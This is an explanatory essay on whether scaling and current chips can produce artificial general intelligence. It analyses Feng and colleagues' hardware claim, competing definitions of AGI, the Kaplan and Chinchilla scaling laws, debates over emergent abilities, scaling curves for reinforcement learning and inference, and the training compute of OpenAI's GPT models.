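# Scaling and the hardware that artificial general intelligence would need

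## The two claims and what they mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work; some definitions add physical work. The closest systems in 2026 are very large neural networks, which developers have improved in good part by making them larger and using more data and more chips. It is an open question whether this kind of growth can produce AGI, and whether today's kind of chip is sufficient or AGI will require a different kind of machine.

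In *How Far Are We From AGI*, a May 2024 survey of the field, Feng, Jin and colleagues expect that AGI will "need the next-generation hardware platforms", which would overcome today's limits and raise both computational and power efficiency. They also expect research on AI systems to allow still larger models trained on more diversified data, an approach they describe as "shown in countless cases to be effective". Each claim is a single sentence with no citation or figure. "AGI", "need" and "next-generation" each have several meanings, and the hardware claim in particular can be anything from nearly a truism to a bold prediction, depending on which meanings a reader picks.

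### Models, computation and chips

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes data in small pieces called tokens; in text, a token is a word or part of one. To train a language model, developers have it predict the next token in an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference means using the finished model to produce answers.

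Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and engineers rate chips by how many FLOP they can perform per second (FLOP/s). To produce one token, a plain model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total. This takes about two FLOP per parameter, or 140 billion FLOP per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A developer trains each model once but must run inference for every user and every question, so a shortage of hardware could prevent people from building AGI, or only from using it.

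An AI chip is a processor with circuits built or adapted for this arithmetic. The most common kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which Nvidia and others first developed for computer graphics. Google designs its own, the TPU (tensor processing unit). Performance depends on memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed, because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between the memory and the chip. If it is too low, the arithmetic units have to wait for data, and utilization, the share of the chip's maximum FLOP/s achieved in real work, drops. Large models are also split across many chips, which have to exchange results. A hardware platform consists of the chips, their memory, the links between them, and the racks and data center that house, power and cool them.

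Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, data or computation while keeping the method the same. Diversified data comes from more kinds of sources, such as other languages, code, images, video, robot recordings or tasks with checkable answers.

### What stood around the claims

The hardware claim comes at the end of a short review of the products on sale at the time. Feng and colleagues name two generations of Nvidia GPU, Ampere and Hopper, as the cornerstones of the leading models, then list alternatives: TPUs, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure (FPGAs), Amazon's Inferentia and a processor for language models from the company Groq. They say that serving the 70-billion-parameter Llama model without special optimization takes eight of Nvidia's A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 140 gigabytes, which is too much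 for one chip but would fit on two. The rest of the memory is available for intermediate results and users' conversations. They also say that an Nvidia system with 144 terabytes of shared memory makes very large models easier to program, and that a Qualcomm card can serve a model of 100 billion parameters on 150 watts. They liken that power to an LED light bulb's, though a household LED bulb draws closer to ten watts.

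None of this bears on how much computation AGI would take, and the survey contains no estimate of it. The survey does establish that large models place heavy demands on memory and that chip makers were responding. To draw conclusions from this about what AGI needs, one would have to quantify both the demand and the supply.

The same survey offers better support elsewhere. It attributes the energy use of AI models more to moving data than to arithmetic, and it mentions physical limits, such as how many semiconductor devices fit on a flat surface before it overheats. It also summarizes a workshop talk by Song Han, a specialist in efficient AI computing, who described a tension between the demand for computing and its supply. His remedy was mostly to shrink models until they run on cheap devices, with hardware and software designed together. A person can therefore accept that computing is scarce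 without concluding that the solution is to wait for a new hardware platform.

### Which AGI

Feng and colleagues sort AGI into three levels. Embryonic AGI, where they place GPT-4, matches or beats humans on particular benchmarks. Superhuman AGI can fully replace humans in real-world tasks, such as driving a car without human intervention. Ultimate AGI improves itself without human help, though they say it may be unattainable.

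Their table of criteria also requires an AGI at the Superhuman level or above to be "built with data, power and compute efficiency". A system that outdid humans at every task but drew as much power as a city would therefore fall short of that level. This makes the hardware claim, that AGI needs more efficient platforms, partly true by definition. The only open question is whether the efficiency has to come from hardware or could come from better software.

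In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it works. Their performance levels begin with Emerging, which is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Competent means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and Expert means at least the 90th. Exceptional and Superhuman are higher still. The definition doesn't require physical tasks, and a demonstrated ability counts even if nobody deploys it. They think Competent AGI is closest to what most people mean by AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind report on the transition from AGI to superintelligence, also uses the Competent level as its threshold. The threshold doesn't include efficiency, so a single system that met it would qualify even if it needed an entire data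 center. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), another DeepMind framework, also compares AI with people, but divides the comparison into aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this definition near their Exceptional level and say that defining AGI by economic value implies deployment. Deployment would greatly increase the hardware needed, because replacing most paid work would take enough chips to run a vast number of copies at once, on top of the chips that trained the model.

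Some tests of AGI include physical tasks. At the workshop that Feng and colleagues summarize, Oriol Vinyals cited a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus, under which an AGI must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on difficult cognitive exams and assemble a model car with robotic hands. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks, one of which is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a system would have to succeed at only three of the five, so it could pass without cooking. Where physical work is required, response time and battery life also matter, because a robot cannot carry a data center and cannot always wait for a response from one.

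People who agree on the facts about current models still disagree on whether AGI exists. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". In the same briefing, he also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Two weeks later, Musser collected the views of several researchers in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because he considers generality separate from skill. If he is right, the hardware claim was already false when Feng and colleagues made it, since those models ran on ordinary GPUs and TPUs. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system should not consume vast computing power for the simplest query. By that standard, a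 system that achieved general intelligence only by using far more hardware would fall short.

### Senses of "need" and "next-generation"

In the strictest sense, "AGI needs new hardware" means that no quantity of today's chips would be enough, at any price or over any length of time. Genewein and colleagues give a general reason to doubt this: an AI system is a program, and the same program can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. A weaker machine with enough memory would give the same answers more slowly. A practical version of the claim could still be true, because a system that took a year to produce each sentence would be useless as a general intelligence. Anyone defending the strict version therefore has to show that no buildable collection of today's chips would be large and fast enough.

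"Need" can also refer to cost. Perhaps a laboratory could build one AGI on existing hardware, but running it would cost so much that few people could use it. The relevant measures here are energy per answer and price-performance, which is the computation a chip delivers per dollar of its price at a stated numerical precision. Han raised this kind of concern at the workshop, because he wanted AI that could serve everyone on cheap devices.

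Or the claim may be only about timing, meaning that AGI would come later without new hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the gain from better algorithms 3 times. Together, these increase effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware, about 11-fold a year. If, for illustration, AGI took a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest training runs, developers would close the gap in a little under three years at that pace. They would need about three and a half years if chips stopped improving while the other two trends held. Better chips matter more once budgets stop growing, when the wait would be roughly four and a half years with them and more than six without. The rates are uncertain, as Genewein and colleagues warn, but the example shows that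 a standstill in chips could cause a short delay or a long one, depending on spending and algorithms.

"Next-generation" is just as vague. In the mildest sense, it means newer chips of the same basic design, as when Nvidia's Blackwell succeeded Hopper. A more demanding sense keeps digital electronics but arranges them differently, for instance by putting memory and arithmetic much closer together. The most radical sense covers machines that compute with different physics, such as analog circuits or quantum devices. Feng and colleagues do not say which sense they mean, but their usage suggests a mild one, because they introduce their review of GPUs, TPUs and similar products as a discussion of "next-generation computing platforms".

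If both parts are read mildly, the claim is that AGI will come sooner on the successors of 2024's chips. Hardly anyone would dispute this, since newer chips do more work per dollar. On one view it has already come true. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, with 400,000 more to come. Huang sells those GPUs, and this was his second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot noted in the title of its article, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Even if Huang is right, this is little evidence that AGI needed the newer chips. OpenAI bought them because they were the best available, and more Hopper chips, or a longer training run on them, might have produced the same model. The number of chips had also increased. In 2024 Feng and colleagues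 pictured future models training on ten thousand accelerators, about a tenth of the number used for Astra.

The opposite extreme is the claim that AGI is impossible without machines that use different physics. James (2020), in *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development*, partly took this view. He complained that engineers treat the AI chip as an accelerator for software when they should treat it as "the primary building block for general intelligence". His survey of candidates includes digital neural chips, quantum processors and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's neurons and synapses. The benchmark is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Yet James argued for new chips on the grounds that software alone cannot achieve the compactness and energy efficiency that such systems require, and one of his examples is a robot that plays football. His argument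 supports new hardware for a machine that has to carry its own computer and power supply, but it gives no reason to think that a data center full of GPUs could not do the cognitive part.

### The two arguments as premises

Feng and colleagues do not spell out an argument for the hardware claim. A version strong enough to be interesting would run as follows:

1. AGI needs far more computation than today's platforms give.
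2. Neither improving those platforms nor building more of them can supply it.
3. A new kind of platform can supply it.
4. Therefore, AGI needs a new kind of platform.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which rules out reaching AGI by improving the existing design. "Next-generation" must therefore mean a real change of design, not just the next model of GPU, and anyone defending the conclusion has to show that ordinary improvement will not be enough to reach AGI. Premise 3 is needed because premises 1 and 2 on their own are equally compatible with AGI never arriving.

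Premise 1 also depends on an unstated assumption about algorithms. The computation a task requires depends on the method, so better algorithms would lower the requirement even if hardware did not improve. The premise therefore has to hold for the algorithms developers will have when they build AGI, and nobody knows yet what those will be. "Computation" must also include memory and data movement, because a platform with ample FLOP/s could still be too slow if either were inadequate.

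The case for scaling can be set out the same way:

5. Larger models and more diversified data have worked so far.
6. They will go on working.
7. What they deliver will be enough for AGI.
8. Therefore, scaling leads to AGI.

Feng and colleagues assert premise 5 outright, and their hopes for still larger models depend on premise 6, but they do not assert premise 7. In their roadmap, they make substantial gains in model scale and in the size and quality of the data a requirement for the step from Embryonic to Superhuman AGI, without claiming that these gains would be enough. Elsewhere they warn of diminishing returns, with ever smaller improvements requiring exponentially more resources, and they doubt that scale alone can teach creative thought, real-world intuition or ethical reasoning. So it would be unfair to read "countless cases", which supports premise 5, as a promise of AGI. Past successes,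 however many, leave premise 7 open unless something connects the measured gains to the abilities AGI requires.

The two arguments conflict in places. Much of premise 1's plausibility comes from scaling, because if ever larger models are the way to AGI, demand for computation keeps rising. But the successes behind premise 5 came almost entirely from improving GPUs and TPUs and buying more of them, and premise 2 holds only if that approach stops supplying enough computation. Premise 7 could also fail for reasons unrelated to chips. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods lack some of what human-level AGI needs, including the ability to keep learning after training. If that is the obstacle, a new platform might make experiments cheaper, but someone would still have to find the missing method.

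## What scaling laws predict

The main evidence for premise 6, that larger models and more data will keep working, comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. Researchers measure this error as the loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. The loss would be 0.69 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half, and zero for a model that always gave it a probability of one.

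To find a scaling law, researchers train many models by the same method but with different sizes and amounts of data. They record each model's final loss, then adjust the constants in a formula until it matches the recorded losses as closely as possible. The formula predicts the loss of a model larger than any they have trained, and they can test the prediction by training that model.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

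In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how loss changes with scale in the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When data and training time were plentiful, loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, falling by about 5% with each doubling. Loss also followed power laws in the amount of data and compute. A network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered far less than its size.

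Kaplan and colleagues also found that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but only about double the training data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such models were far too large for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones used up the compute before they had seen enough text. By comparing the best sizes across budgets,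 they found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and normally shrinks on a schedule over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. A model measured partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so using a single schedule distorted their comparison of adding data with adding parameters.

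Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule on Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it did worse than Gopher on only 4 of 62 tasks. Since the two models used equal compute, these results are good evidence for the new split, although they come from a single pair of large runs.

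The formula they fitted is now the standard one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because many different words can follow most phrases. A/N^a is the extra loss due to a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited training data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters and data can remove.

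The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong, however. They implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla itself had used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the cause after reconstructing 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart. The fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding one exponent for publication had made the fit worse still. The original margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

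L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it agrees with the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The recommended split survived the correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 re-examination, also confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis in several ways.

### Splitting a compute budget

The best split between parameters and tokens follows algebraically from the formula. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, of which two go to making the prediction and about four to working out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget, a developer who wants more parameters has to train on fewer tokens.

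Suppose the developer raises N by 1% and lowers D by 1%. The parameter term shrinks by about a × 1% of its value, and the data term grows by about b × 1% of its value. The exchange pays as long as the reduction is larger than the increase, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best size, and the best amount of data follows:

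N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

Here G is the constant (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). With the corrected values, N grows as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49, so the two should grow at nearly the same rate.

The same constants show why Chinchilla beat Gopher. For Gopher, the parameter term is 0.050 and the data term is 0.132, which means the model was large enough but was trained on too little text. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.082 and 0.075, so its total reducible loss is 0.157, compared with 0.182 for Gopher at the same compute.

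This split gives the lowest loss for a training budget, but a developer also has to pay for inference. The best model for a training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP has about 96 billion parameters. By the corrected formula, a model half that size could reach the same loss with two and a half times as many tokens. Training it would take about 26% more compute, but each answer would take half as much. If the model has many users, the compute saved on inference outweighs the extra training compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than was most efficient, because of hardware constraints.

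### Three tenfold steps

When a developer always uses the best split, the reducible loss falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is C^−0.178 with the corrected constants. Ten to the power −0.178 is 0.66, so each tenfold rise in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, three such steps look like this:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
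|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10²⁵ | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 0.042 | 1.859 |

Each step removes the same proportion of the reducible loss, but the absolute reduction shrinks from 0.048 to 0.032 to 0.021, while each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. A thousandfold increase in compute removes 71% of the reducible loss but only 5% of the total loss. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.1% to 15.6%, and the maximum, set by E, is 16.2%.

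These figures are extrapolations. The table starts a little above Chinchilla's budget and ends about 1,700 times beyond it, and the 50 trillion tokens in the last row assume that enough good text exists. The constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E at 0.03, which is equal to most of the reducible loss left in the last row. At 10²⁶ FLOP and above, their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

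### Lower loss and new abilities

A 5% improvement in total loss may matter more than its size suggests. Most of the loss is noise that no model can remove, and Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that even a small reduction towards that minimum could mean a large gain in quality. We can only tell whether it does by looking at what the models can do.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected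 that the type of model was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, then did better than chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which suggests that GPT-3 had been too small.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but its score on a test that credits only perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

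"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that apparent sudden jumps in ability as models grow can come from how their answers are scored. The paper tests this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Performance rose smoothly with model size when the scoring counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. Even the small models scored above chance under the strict scoring when they were given many more test questions. The paper also finds that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a multiple-choice answer full marks or none.

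Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they had found that the loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still flat. But they thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer cannot earn partial credit. In reply, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks by the probability that Google's LaMDA models assigned to the right option, and the jumps disappeared there too.

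Later work has found abrupt changes that remain even with better scoring. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times from different random starting points. It tracked the probability of the correct next token, a continuous measure, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability stayed near zero for much of the training and then rose sharply. The timing of this jump varied between runs, and some of the smaller models never made it. Larger models made it earlier on average and more reliably.

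Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier tokens to use. When they copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it, they recovered most of the ability. Their models were tiny and their tasks simple, and the jumps occurred during training, whereas Wei and colleagues had compared finished models of different sizes. Still, the result shows how loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill suddenly, because loss averages over thousands of small skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that scoring explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

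The dispute matters less for forecasting than it may seem. A smooth curve for individual digits or tokens helps a forecaster who knows which skill to measure. But users often need the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong token may not run. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data and found that performance on practical tasks closely followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases.

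Loss predicts ability more reliably when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models with equal loss then have equal abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. If a developer changes the data, equal loss no longer guarantees equal abilities. Researchers can therefore infer little from a law measured on one collection of text about the "diversified data" that Feng and colleagues recommend, and have to test mixed data separately.

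### Curves for reinforcement learning

The laws above concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning has a curve of a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring it, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practiced mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training. After every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times and recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct. The results fitted this formula:

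R = R₀ + (P − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and P is the ceiling that R approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. On a logarithmic scale of compute, the pass rate rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off.

In some of the fits, s was about 2, which means a model has made 1% of its gain at a tenth of M, half at M and 99% at ten times M. Nearly all of the gain comes within a hundredfold range of compute, and further training of the same kind adds almost nothing. Pretraining has no such end point in practice, because each tenfold increase in compute removes another third of the remaining reducible loss.

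A plausible cause of the flattening is the training method itself. The training software compares several answers to the same problem and adjusts the model towards the better ones. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* that such comparisons become more common as a model improves, and that this may explain part of the diminishing returns.

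To test the curve's predictions, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extrapolated to 100,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the forecast. The several training recipes they compared had different ceilings. In one baseline recipe, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A flat curve therefore shows only that one combination of model, data and recipe has stopped improving.

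It is also hard to locate a ceiling before reaching it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Both fit the measured range almost perfectly, but only the S-curve has a ceiling. The simpler law must eventually fail, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Predictions up to twice the compute used for the fit, a much smaller extrapolation than Chinchilla's, were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

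### Longer thinking at inference

Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers or attempt a problem many times. A model with 70 billion parameters that writes 32,000 tokens of reasoning uses at least 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That is negligible compared with the compute used in training, but it is needed again for every question.

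Wei and colleagues report that the models of 2022 needed about 10²³ FLOP of training compute before writing out intermediate steps worked better than answering directly. Reinforcement learning has since taught smaller models to reason at length.

The curve for repeated attempts follows from basic probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer, then k independent attempts solve the problem with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance and a hundred give 99%. At p = 0.1%, it takes about 700 attempts to reach a 50% chance, and if p is zero, no number of attempts helps. Extra attempts therefore bring quick gains on problems the model sometimes solves, but slow gains on those it almost never solves. Without a checker, the gain is smaller because a correct answer may go unrecognized among the wrong ones.

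The effect of lengthening a single chain of reasoning is harder to describe with a formula, because later steps build on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues argue that longer chains also bring diminishing returns, since many reasoning tokens leave the answer unchanged, but they do not measure a curve. Any inference curve gives the accuracy of one fixed model on one set of problems, so a better model will have a different curve.

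### How far a curve reaches

Even a careful fit can mislead outside the range it covers. The law that Kaplan and colleagues published described models across six orders of magnitude in size, but it was still wrong about how much training data to use. They also calculated that two of their laws would contradict each other at a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to fail by that scale.

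The accuracy of a scaling law depends heavily on how researchers run the small experiments behind it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. They could see no law when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check their conclusions.

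Error also grows as predictions move further outside the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on the same training runs. In one comparison, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The newer formula nearly halved the error inside the range but was hardly better far outside it (2.32 against 2.46). In a second comparison, the newer formula's error far outside the range was much lower (1.57 against 9.82). The choice of formula can therefore matter a great deal where there are no data to guide it.

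Genewein and colleagues likewise describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, with known cases where simple laws break down. A developer can use a carefully fitted curve to predict results within the tested range and somewhat beyond it, for the same training method and kind of data. Predictions have extended beyond the tested range by a factor of nearly 200 in compute for Chinchilla's pretraining, and by a factor of two or three in the reinforcement learning tests described here. This supports premise 6 for the next few steps of scaling, but it does not establish premise 7, because nobody knows what loss or pass rate would amount to AGI.

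## The record of scaling with larger models and more varied data

A single study of scaling may involve hundreds of trained models, so "countless cases" is hardly an exaggeration at small sizes. There are far fewer cases at the largest sizes. In data from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the compute used to train published models, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the trend continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Developers of the largest models also changed their methods from one generation to the next, so a model's improvement over its predecessor can't automatically be credited to scale.

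### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT models are the most familiar evidence for scaling. Rough estimates of their training compute are as follows:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | more than GPT-4.5 |

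The GPT-3 figure follows from the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The GPT-2 figure comes from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, which would come to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies that the chips ran at about a third of full speed, which is plausible for a run of that size.

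The GPT-3 project provides the cleanest test of size in the series. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture. In one test, the models had to supply the last word of a passage that makes sense only as a whole. Without any worked examples, the smallest model got 42.7% right and the largest 76.2%, and scores rose with each increase in size. Scores on some other tests barely improved. On a set of logical inference questions that other researchers had written to fool language models, all but the largest model stayed at chance.

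The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is larger and harder to interpret. On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and GPT-4, trained with roughly 60 times the compute, scored 86.4%. But Chinchilla had already reached 67.6% with less than twice GPT-3's compute, mainly because it was a smaller model trained on far more text. A developer could therefore have closed more than half of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on this test with relatively little extra compute, by using it better. GPT-4 was also trained with human feedback, unlike the original GPT-3. OpenAI's models became much better as it scaled them up, but we cannot tell from the series how much of the improvement came from scale.

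### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve on its earlier models mostly by using more compute for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At a utilization of 35%, that is about 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 to 25 times GPT-4's training compute.

Many users found the result disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Whether GPT-4.5 was a failure of scaling depends on the comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier model that also answered without a long chain of reasoning. The score rose from 53.6% to 71.4% on graduate-level science questions and from 9.3% to 36.7% on a mathematics competition. These are large gains,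 but o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 79.7% and 87.3% on the same tests.

GPT-5 followed six months later. It beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, although OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Every earlier model in the series had used more training compute than its predecessor, with about a 100-fold increase for each whole version number.

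Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to more productive post-training, the later stage of training that includes reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then improved post-training so much that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

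OpenAI had several reasons not to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Experiments on large models are slow and expensive, good post-training data take time to collect, and competitors were ahead in coding. Chips were also scarce. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed 200,000 or more. He thinks it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up nearly half of the company's chips for three months when it also needed them for users and experiments.

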